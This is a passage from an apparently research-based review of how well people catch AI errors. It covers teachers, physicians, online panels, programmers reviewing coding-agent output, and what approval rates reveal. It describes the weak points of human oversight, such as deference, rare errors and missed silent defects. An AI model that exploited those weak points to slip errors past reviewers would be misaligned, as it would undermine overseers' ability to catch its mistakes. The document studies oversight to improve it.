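*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and gave the mark they thought it deserved. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. The mark they saw was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2.

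A list beside the exercise showed which of the student's answers were correct, so teachers only had to notice that the total didn't match. The table shows how far their own marks were, on average, from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3.

| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

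With adjustments for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or about 22%, in the harsh version. It made no significant difference in the lenient version. So the source can matter for at least some mistakes, but it explains a small part of the error that teachers left in the marks. They also left large errors in marks from colleagues, which supports much of Zwaan and colleagues' objection.

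The lack of an effect in the lenient version is uncertain, because the plausible range runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, which includes the increase found for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions. Teachers were also further from the fair mark in the lenient version, whoever had supposedly given the 5, perhaps because they were reluctant to give anyone a 2.

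We can't tell from an average gap how many teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved the mark halfway to the fair one, or that half of them corrected it fully and half left it alone. For the student, a correction to 7 is nearly as good as a correction to 8, but a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a benefit, can't be partly corrected.

Teachers accepted a harsh mark more readily from an AI, and Goulas and colleagues attribute much of this effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent and responsible. This explanation is tentative because teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing their marks, and may have been justifying them. The paper is also hard to follow on this point. It reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, but its explanation for the harsh version relies on the AI label being linked to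 higher perceived ability.

The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were not always reliable, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology oversee it better. If the harshness result extends to benefits offices, wrongly refused claims would be harder to catch than wrongly approved ones, but one school exercise per teacher is weak evidence for this.

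### An AI that gradually gets worse

Planting a fixed mistake tests whether someone can spot a bad output, but an overseer may also need to spot a bad system, such as an AI that used to work well and has begun to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds and made it less and less reliable as the experiment went on.

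The physicians' own diagnoses became less accurate as the AI's did. This happened even when they had to classify the recording themselves before they could use the AI's answer, a step meant to make them think independently. It also happened when they were more accurate than the AI.

Physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. They seem to have sensed that something was going wrong, but a doctor who feels less sure of a diagnosis may blame the recording or her own hearing before she suspects the software, and then she wouldn't report a fault. To detect a malfunction, she would have to compare the AI's answers with something she trusted more, and a faint heart sound gives her little to compare them with.

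People can apparently keep believing an AI's misleading label even after seeing repeated results that contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians gave the treatment to one patient after another and saw each outcome. Both groups responded equally well, but the physicians struggled to learn this from evidence that contradicted the AI.

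### Help that leaves more of the AI's mistakes in place

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave doctors and teachers wrong advice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) instead used mistakes that AI models made on their own. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions like those that come up when people supervise AI. Some were about whether an AI was lying or a robot's plan was dangerous, and others tested facts, reasoning or fairness.

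Complementarity means that people and an AI make different mistakes, so combining their answers could be more accurate than relying on either alone. Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got 65.3% of the questions right, and panels of three people working without AI help got 62.5%. On 12.7% of all questions, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

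Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, called Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that people wouldn't simply pick the one Sonnet rated highest. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

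| | No help, compared with Sonnet | Top-N help from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Split questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Panel accuracy on questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Top-N help, panels correctly answered roughly 220 fewer of the about 1,370 questions that Sonnet got wrong. This cut the number of answers that could have corrected the AI by over 40%. Overall accuracy barely changed because the panels also correctly answered roughly 190 more of the questions that Sonnet got right.

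Splitting questions into smaller ones left people with less to do than intended. On one set of cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. Giving people a list of alternative answers didn't solve the problem either. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but a correct one was on the list, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a more convincing reason.

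The most worrying safety result involves plans for robots to carry out. Panels without help correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed dangerous plans. With help, accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method, while accuracy on safe plans rose. People who had help seem to have approved more plans of both kinds.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the groups' answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In an early comparison on one dataset, the unassisted panels had about seven members and the assisted ones about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so working without AI looked better than it was. The researchers evened up the panel sizes before calculating the figures above.

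People in the unassisted groups never saw an AI answer to reject, so their figures measure how often their own answers would have corrected the model. The model answers used for scoring also weren't always the ones people saw. For two of the eight datasets, the scored models could search the web, while the versions that helped people could not. Still, people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by about 15 points with each of two quite different kinds of help, which would be a surprising coincidence if help had no effect.

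People can trust AI too little as well as too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own impression and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. If both rest on the same scan, a misleading shadow can lead both to the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

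People can undervalue an AI's advice in general and still accept it when they shouldn't. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. As a result, they lost some of the benefit of good advice and were least likely to examine the AI's confident mistakes.

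### Where checking a coding agent breaks down

When a coding agent hands over a whole piece of work rather than a single answer, the person must decide what to check as well as whether it's right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote code straight into their file. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

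In one task, for example, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know the code was wrong.

Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. The researchers traced what they did in 71 silent-defect tasks:

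| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the tasks that stopped before it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked beyond the required check | 65 | 6 relied on the check alone |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 had only general checks, such as rerunning the example |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence on screen but misread it |
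| Fixed it | 26 | 4 knew about the defect but didn't fix it |

Two more participants fixed the defect without going through these stages, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

More than 90% of participants did some extra checking, so people seldom failed because they hadn't checked. More of them failed at working out what could be wrong than at any other step. One participant asked the agent to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. Either can be useful, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. The benefits reviewer would have the same problem if she asked the AI to confirm the claimant's income, because it would add up the same figures and get the same wrong answer. It would be more useful to ask whether the payment was monthly.

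Five participants ran a test that exposed the defect and still missed it. A manager who recorded only whether staff had opened the right document would not notice this kind of failure. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The pattern was similar among radiologists, where those who knew more about mammograms resisted more of the wrong suggestions. Skill at the task may matter more than knowledge of the AI, but no trial has directly compared training in the two.

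The 39% figure depends heavily on the particular defects. People fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising defects. They probably learned from the first round, and some may also have realised that the experiment contained traps. Programmers at work rarely find out so soon which of their solutions failed.

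Stress and time pressure came up when Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users before the experiment. One said that rushing made them "more mindless", and another said that when busy they might not even realise they weren't checking. Others knew they weren't checking and had decided the task wasn't worth it. These are recollections, so they can't show how often people skip checks unknowingly or on purpose.

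### What an approval rate can tell you

Some coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and developers can count how often users say yes. Some users approve without looking, as several people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted. But developers can't tell from the approval rate how common this is, and even a rate of 95% doesn't prove that nobody is paying attention.

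Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. One user refuses 50 requests, including all 10 harmful ones. Another refuses 50 harmless requests. Both approve 95% of requests, but the first catches every harmful request and the second catches none. A perfect overseer would approve 99%, and anyone who approves less than that is refusing some harmless requests.

An approval rate does reveal missed errors if it is higher than the share of requests that deserve approval. If a user approves 995 of those 1,000 requests, she must have approved at least 5 harmful ones:

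harmful requests approved ≥ all requests approved − all harmless requests

To use this, a developer needs to know how many requests were harmful. Approval records alone don't contain that, so someone has to judge the requests independently.

Approving a request is also different from accepting the finished work. A user might sensibly let an agent edit a file because she plans to read the result and can undo the change. In the billing task, every command could have been safe to run even though the code ignored refunds, and a user who studied each command might still never have tested a refund. Missed requests matter much more for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting records or sending a payment, because there may be no later check.

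### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Most of the evidence on catch rates comes from AIs that were wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate.

| Study | AI's accuracy | Share of wrong cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues' mammograms, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 70% after the first 10 | 12 of 40 | Same radiologists with right suggestions | 20% to 46% rated correctly, against 80% to 82% |
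| Qazi and colleagues | 50%, after the researchers added errors | 3 of 6 | Physicians with correct advice | Right diagnosis in 76% of all six cases, against 91% |
| Goulas and colleagues | 0% | The only case | Teachers told that a colleague gave the mark | Off by 1.6 points against 1.4 (harsh), and 1.8 against 1.9 (lenient) |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Fell during the experiment | Rose during the experiment | Physicians who had to answer first | Performance fell with the AI's, even for those who answered first |
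| Shi and colleagues, Top-N | 65% | 35% | Panels without help | 21% right when the AI was wrong, against 37% |
| Shi and colleagues, split questions | 63% | 37% | Panels without help | 22% right when the AI was wrong, against 36% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 33% | 4 of 6 tasks, half of them silent | None without the agent | 39% of silent defects fixed |

The last column mixes different measures, so the rows can't be ranked. Every AI with a fixed accuracy was wrong at least 30% of the time. An office whose AI is wrong in 1% of cases will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than these people did, even if its staff are just as capable.

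Part of the reason is that it makes sense to object less often when errors are rare. In the signal detection model from the first section, the best criterion for objecting is

c = ln(odds that an output is right ÷ cost of a miss relative to a false override) ÷ d′

The calm benefits reviewer has a d′ of 1.9 and acts as though a miss costs 2.4 times as much as a false override. If she keeps both of these constant and adjusts her criterion to how often the AI fails, her results in 200 cases would be:

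| AI outputs that are wrong | Errors | Catch rate | Errors missed | False overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 92% | 8 | 31 |
| 10% | 20 | 60% | 8 | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 16% | 2 | under 1 |

Her catch rate falls from 92% to 16% without any loss of attention or skill. When almost every recommendation is right, a slight doubt is usually a false alarm, and she learns to ignore it. In the middle row, the AI makes a fifth as many errors as in the top row, but she misses just as many because she has become more willing to accept its output. Buying a better AI would save her many needless objections without protecting any more claimants. These figures come from a simple model, and real reviewers may adjust too much or too little.

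Her attention may also drift. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliable automation led people to monitor it less. One of their interviewees described checking an AI's work closely at first, then stopping once it seemed to do a good job. Less attention would make her worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, on top of any change in her criterion.

Their experiment gives weak evidence of how quickly this could happen. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, people fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. One success may have been enough to restore people's trust. But the second figure comes from only six people, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.046), and people did no better overall on silent defects that came after an obvious failure than on those that came before one. The experiment also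 didn't vary how common errors were. To test the effect of that, researchers would need to give people hundreds of correct outputs for every few wrong ones, which would be closer to an overseer's ordinary working week than any of these experiments.

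## How often do people catch their own errors when they work with AI?

A person's own error is a wrong judgement they have already formed or committed to, whether or not an AI suggested it. When the benefits reviewer approves an AI's mistaken refusal, the error counts as hers too. In the calm version of the earlier example, she approved 8 bad recommendations and rejected 9 good ones, so she got 17 of 200 cases wrong. A manager who relies on her as a safeguard needs to know how many of those 17 errors she would find without help.

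The figures on how often people catch their own errors come from studies of work done without AI. Research on AI-assisted work has mostly used less direct measures, such as how well people's confidence matches their accuracy or whether they change their minds when they should.

### Slips are easier to notice than mistakes

Researchers who study human error distinguish between carrying out a plan badly and having a bad plan. If the reviewer means to click "pay" and clicks "refuse", she has made a slip. If she means to open the bank statement and forgets, that is a lapse. If she misreads a one-off payment as monthly income and so refuses the claim, she has made what these researchers call a mistake, because she did what she intended but her plan was wrong.

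People can notice a slip because the result differs from what they wanted, but after a mistake the result is what they wanted, so nothing looks odd. The psychologist James Reason, whom Flight Safety Foundation quotes, adds that the ideal plan isn't always obvious, so mistakes can "pass unnoticed for long periods".

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews several experiments that compared how often people notice slips and mistakes. In one by Allwood, 16 people thought aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 69% of their errors overall, including 87% of errors in carrying out a method (roughly, slips) but only 52% of errors in the method itself (roughly, mistakes).

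In another experiment, by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people searched a database and noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In one version of the task, they missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of the mistakes they made while solving unfamiliar problems. The gap was wider in the other version, where they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of these mistakes.

Diary studies overstate how often people catch their own everyday errors, because people can't record an error that nobody noticed. Sellen's diary study, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, collected nearly 600 errors, and according to Alexander, another person had to step in for only about 16% of them.

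Observers find much lower rates of self-detection. In a hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving out medicines. The nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were missed doses, which leave nothing to look at. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, but staff had filed only 36 reports.

Researchers for the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) analysed radio conversations on freight lines and found that 95% of errors went undetected. Speakers corrected their own errors in 45% of the remaining cases, or about 2% of all errors. However, 79% of the conversations contained at least one error, so many of the errors were probably too small to bother correcting.

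The figure from aviation falls between these extremes. Alexander analysed 245 incident reports from airline crews. In the 224 where she could tell who noticed the error, it was the person who made it in 54 (24%) and an air traffic controller in 118 (53%). Pilots detected only 14% of their own slips and 19% of their own mistakes, which seems to contradict the laboratory results. She attributes this to pilots correcting most slips before there is anything to report. The 24% therefore covers only errors that someone noticed and that caused enough trouble to report. In one audit that placed observers on ordinary airline flights, around half of the errors went undetected.

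Of 120 errors that someone in the cockpit detected, routine checks revealed 37 and a suspicion that something was wrong revealed 18. The experiments on stress and confidence concern this kind of suspicion. A routine check can also catch an error when the person feels sure they are right.

When the benefits reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, she has usually made a mistake rather than a slip, and she seldom sees a result that contradicts it because the file closes after the refusal goes out. Her situation is closer to the nurses' than to that of the people who solved statistics problems in a laboratory, so she would probably find well under half of her 17 errors. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these studies was using an AI.

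### Does AI sharpen or blunt self-knowledge?

An AI's answer gives people something to compare with their own, but it can also make them less likely to look again. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a common pattern in which instant, fluent answers make a problem feel easy, so people, especially beginners, accept the answers without checking them.

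In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, some people made diagnostic decisions unaided, some had AI help with judging the case, and others had AI help with both remembering the information and judging it. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked unaided. Those who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who also handed over memory became underconfident.

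*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a larger project by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 people in one study and 452 in another. Participants solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so AI doesn't account for all 4 points. A more distinctive result was that overestimation depended less on skill, or not at all, when people used AI. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most.

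*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested whether it helps to warn people about their overconfidence, using tasks in which they predicted someone's income. In the first study, 128 people worked without AI; 90.6% were overconfident and 0.8% were underconfident. In the second, 159 people did a practice round and learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or about right. They then made 20 more predictions, either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help.

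Knowing their own tendency didn't make people more accurate or better calibrated when they continued alone. Accuracy and calibration both improved among people who answered first and then saw the AI's answer and its confidence. But Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing too readily with the AI and adopting its confidence, not to judging its advice better.

Copying an AI's confidence can look like self-knowledge. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and always reports that it is 80% sure. Someone who copies both its answers and its confidence will also be 80% sure and right 80% of the time, so she will be perfectly calibrated, with a confidence bias of zero. But she will be just as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, so her confidence won't help her choose which decisions to recheck.

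Participants in *Knowing (Not) to Know* didn't see the AI's answers until the end, so copying can't explain the results. In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of flats. In the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Before they began, randomly chosen participants saw charts and three examples that explained how each piece of information affected the AI's predictions in general.

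People who saw these explanations judged their own ability more accurately. They delegated more often and were better at choosing which cases to delegate. The improvement came mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might see that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and realise that she may have been misjudging new clients. She would then know which kind of case to worry about, but not which of her past decisions were wrong.

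### Why these findings can all be true

People usually can't see their own accuracy, so they estimate it from clues such as how hard a problem felt and how quickly an answer came. AI can change these clues in different ways, so the experiments don't necessarily conflict if people judge their own accuracy better with AI in some and worse in others.

A fluent answer makes a problem feel solved, which would explain why people who handed over their judgement became overconfident. An explanation of unfamiliar logic gives experts a reason to doubt themselves, and in *Knowing (Not) to Know* they received it before there was any answer to rely on. When people see the AI's answer and its confidence together, they can adopt both, so their calibration may improve without their learning anything about themselves. It is harder to explain why people who handed over memory as well as judgement were underconfident.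 Perhaps they had done so little of the work that they had hardly any clues left to judge themselves by.

Koch proposes a similar account, in which AI improves people's visible work faster than their understanding, and they judge themselves by the work. He presents this as a working model and says the direct evidence covers few kinds of task. He cites two experiments that fit it. In one, by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was removed. An explanation may therefore improve or harm self-knowledge, depending on whether it shows people a gap in their reasoning or merely sounds convincing.

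Much of this research measures confidence bias, but the reviewer needs metacognitive sensitivity to find her own errors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured that sensitivity in 704 people in five groups. It used the same scale as the 2015 stress experiment, on which 0.5 is chance level. People without AI averaged 0.75 and people with AI alone averaged 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

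The result doesn't show that AI is harmless either. The calculation had to leave out people whose answers were all right or all wrong, which left only 82 people without AI and 74 with AI alone. Given the spread of their scores, a true fall of up to about 0.14 is plausible, which is larger than the gap between the high-cortisol and low-cortisol groups in the stress experiment. People in this study also tended to underestimate their scores on the final test, by 0.9 questions out of six without AI and by 0.5 with AI alone, so AI users aren't always overconfident.

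### Keeping a belief that the evidence contradicts

People may not change a judgement even when they have good evidence against it. Vinas and colleagues ran two experiments with misleading AI labels, in which each physician chose which of 60 fictitious patients to treat. Half the patients had the label "high sensitivity" to the drug and half had the label "low sensitivity". The drug worked in one experiment and did nothing in the other.

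| | Working drug, "high" patients | Working drug, "low" patients | Useless drug, "high" patients | Useless drug, "low" patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, out of 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

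The experiment with the working drug included 105 physicians, and the other included 118. In both, physicians rated the drug about 20 points more effective for patients labeled "high", although the patients' recoveries did not support this.

The physicians also lost evidence they needed by acting on the labels. With the working drug, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. They had better evidence about the useless drug. They treated an average of 11 "low" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 8 of the treated patients and 13 of the untreated ones would have recovered, roughly the same proportion. But they had to track recoveries in both groups to see this. People tend to give too much weight to patients who took a drug and got better, an error that psychologists call a causal illusion.

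This illusion also occurs without AI, and no group of physicians worked without labels, so their belief that a useless drug worked can't be attributed entirely to the AI. The 20-point gap between the two kinds of patient is better evidence of the AI's influence. Physicians rated the drug only once, at the end, so they may have started with a larger gap and partly corrected it. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that physicians probably assumed the AI had been properly tested. If so, it was reasonable for them to be somewhat reluctant to abandon its labels after 60 patients.

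In the experiment with the working drug, physicians also rated the AI's reliability, but their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed its labels. A physician who rated the system unreliable might therefore have treated her patients much as her more trusting colleagues did.

Relying on an AI could make its later errors harder to notice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece for policymakers and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

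### Noticing an error without changing anything

People may notice a problem and not act on it. A few of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study recognised a defect but didn't fix it, perhaps because they ran out of time, didn't know how or thought it was unimportant.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied revision in more detail. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos alone, on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original on a five-point scale.

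| | Wrong scores planted by the researchers | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | 312 | 960 |
| Experts disagreed with the AI's score | 44% | 10% |
| Experts changed their own rating | 21% | 17% |

As Dong and colleagues conclude, experts often recognise bad AI output without changing their ratings. On the planted errors, this usually isn't a failure, because an expert who has already given a sensible rating should keep it when the AI's score is wrong. Of the ratings that experts changed after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards it. This is about 11 of all 312 ratings, so the AI rarely misled experts into changing their ratings.

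Failing to revise a rating would matter more where the AI's score was sound and the expert's was wrong. On the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's view, so most of their original error remained. But it's debatable how much they should have revised their ratings. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which favours the AI. When the researchers instead used the average of the experts' first ratings, excluding the highest and lowest, the AI was off by 0.85 points and the median expert by 0.87. An expert with no more reason to trust the AI than herself could reasonably keep her own rating.

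The few revisions were also concentrated on a small share of the scores, and no expert changed a rating on 81% of the correct AI scores. The published percentages imply that nearly all the revisions concerned about 15 scores, and that roughly nine in ten experts revised their ratings of those. This suggests that the experts weren't generally stubborn and would change their minds when the AI raised a convincing point.

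### AI as a second reader

When a person decides first and the AI comments afterwards, the AI acts as a second reader that checks for the person's errors, whereas in human oversight the person usually checks the AI's work. Because the person's first answer can't be a copy of the AI's, each has a chance to catch what the other missed.

In an *EduPanel* video about cell division, the narrator said that DNA is copied in the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI pointed out the error. Across the 86 unaltered scores, Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases where the AI seemed to have noticed something the experts as a group had missed, and some of these may have been ordinary disagreements. The experts rated each video twice, and no comparison group did so without AI, so some of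 their improvement may have come from practice.

How much an AI second reader helps depends on which of its objections the person accepts. Suppose a benefits reviewer decides 200 claims by herself and gets 20 wrong. The AI then objects to 12 of those 20, but also to 18 of the 180 she got right.

| What she does with the AI's objections | Errors she corrects | New errors she makes | Wrong decisions at the end |
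|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts them all | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| Accepts 9 of the 12 good ones and 3 of the 18 bad ones | 9 | 3 | 14 |

In this example the AI makes more errors than she does, so she would do worse if she always deferred to it. It still helps her if she can tell its good objections from its bad ones. She would be more likely to tell them apart if each objection came with evidence she could check, such as the date of the back payment.

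People who know the limits of their own judgement might be better at choosing which objections to accept. Jussupow set out to test this in *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making* with 117 medical students and doctors, who made 150 diagnoses from CT scans, first without AI and then with it. Jussupow predicted that those with better self-knowledge would rely on the AI more appropriately and perform better, but did not present this as a finding.

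People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it. Cau and Spano found that people agreed with the AI too often even when they had given their own answer first. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, physicians who also answered first became less accurate when the AI did. Using the AI as a second reader also helps little if the reviewer has already adopted its answer, because the AI will probably repeat its own error.

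### What happens under stress or reward

None of the studies described here measured how many of their own errors people found when they had AI advice and were under stress, or when they were offered money or praise. The nearest evidence on reward comes from *Designing Against Deskilling*, in which one group worked under a scheme that rewarded effort. As far as the study could detect, this group's confidence was no better or worse than other groups' at separating right answers from wrong ones. The group also misjudged their test scores by about as much as everyone else. A reward for effort is quite different from the reviewer's fee for each closed case, and the study measured confidence rather than whether people corrected their errors.

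The closest evidence on stress comes from the cortisol experiments, which involved no AI. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets gradually weaken people's ability to detect errors in highly automated work, especially when questioning the system is more trouble than it seems to be worth. He bases this partly on his own research but doesn't report a comparison of the same work with and without pressure.

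A direct test would randomly assign people to work with AI advice under stress or in calm conditions, then let them reopen a limited number of their decisions. Researchers could count how many errors participants found and how many correct decisions they changed to wrong ones. Researchers would also need to hide the AI's confidence from some participants. Otherwise, a stressed person who no longer sensed when she might be wrong could copy the AI's confidence and appear well calibrated, even though she could not tell which of its errors she had approved.

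## Can sensors or activity logs detect a strained operator?

Researchers can induce stress in an experiment, but an organisation would have to detect it while people work. Asking reviewers isn't enough, because their judgement can suffer even when they don't feel stressed. An employer could instead record their pulse with a wristband, film their faces, or log how quickly they close cases. The evidence on body sensors below comes from people who had no AI advice. One proposal concerns the review of AI output, but it is untested.

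### From a fast pulse to a wrong decision

Suppose the benefits reviewer's wristband shows a pulse of 95. To conclude that she is about to approve a bad refusal, her manager would have to assume that the pulse reflects stress, that the stress has impaired her judgement, and that the impairment will make her get this case wrong.

Any of these assumptions can fail. She may have just climbed the stairs and not be stressed at all. She may be stressed and thinking well, since moderate stress can improve performance, as Conklin, Gao and North (2026) note in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. Even if her judgement has got worse, most of her decisions will still be right. In the earlier example, pressure reduced her sensitivity, but she still got 179 of 200 cases right.

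| Signal | What it measures | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | How fast the heart beats | Standing, walking, caffeine, excitement |
| Heart-rate variability | How much the time between beats varies, which usually falls under mental strain | Breathing, age, fitness |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, which helps the skin conduct electricity | Heat, movement, pleasant excitement |
| Pupil size | Widening of the pupil with effort and arousal | Brightness of the room and screen |
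| Facial expression | Movements of the facial muscles, from video | Talking, politeness, culture |
| Brain signals (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Blinking, clenching the jaw |
| Work logs | Decision speed, number of alerts, switching between tasks | Difficulty of the cases, practice |

Most of the body signals respond to arousal in general, so skin conductance alone can't distinguish a reviewer who is anxious about her backlog from one who is excited about her bonus. Researchers also disagree about how to read some signals. A more variable heartbeat usually suggests that someone is relaxed, but the researchers in the 2015 experiment on stress and self-knowledge took it as a sign of stress.

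Combining signals works better than using one alone, at least in a laboratory. Conklin and colleagues cite research that identified mental workload with over 90% accuracy by combining data from eye trackers and sensors worn on the body. They also cite an experiment by Aricò and others, in a realistic air traffic control setting, where an EEG measure of workload determined when automation took over some of the work. Conklin and colleagues give no comparable accuracy figure for ordinary work, and they consider this kind of equipment too invasive or fragile for a submarine's control room.

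A laboratory score of 90% usually means that the software could tell which task the researchers had set, such as an easy or a hard one. It is harder to tell whether strain is affecting an operator's decisions, which is what a manager needs to know, because someone can work hard on a difficult task and still do it well.

Work logs need no sensors, but they are just as ambiguous. A run of quick approvals could mean that the reviewer has stopped reading, or that she has twenty simple renewals in a row. Slow decisions aren't necessarily more accurate either. In Johnson's experiment, the people with more at stake took longer but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong, so an alarm triggered only by fast decisions would have missed them.

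The number of alerts is better evidence about the job than about the person doing it. Conklin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. That workload is enough to show, without measuring an analyst's pulse, that she can't read every alert carefully.

### Does stress show in the face?

In *Multimodal stress assessment* (2025), Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues compared several of these signals in the same people. They recruited 105 young adults at a German university for two sessions on consecutive days. One session was the Trier test, and the other was a friendly version with easy sums and judges who chatted warmly with the participants. Half the participants stood and half sat.

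As expected, the Trier test raised cortisol, heart rate and self-reported stress. The published effect sizes give a rough estimate of how well each measure could identify a stressful session if a monitor raised an alarm above some cut-off. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change in questionnaire score | 80% |
| Largest rise in cortisol | 67% |
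| Largest rise in heart rate | 66% |

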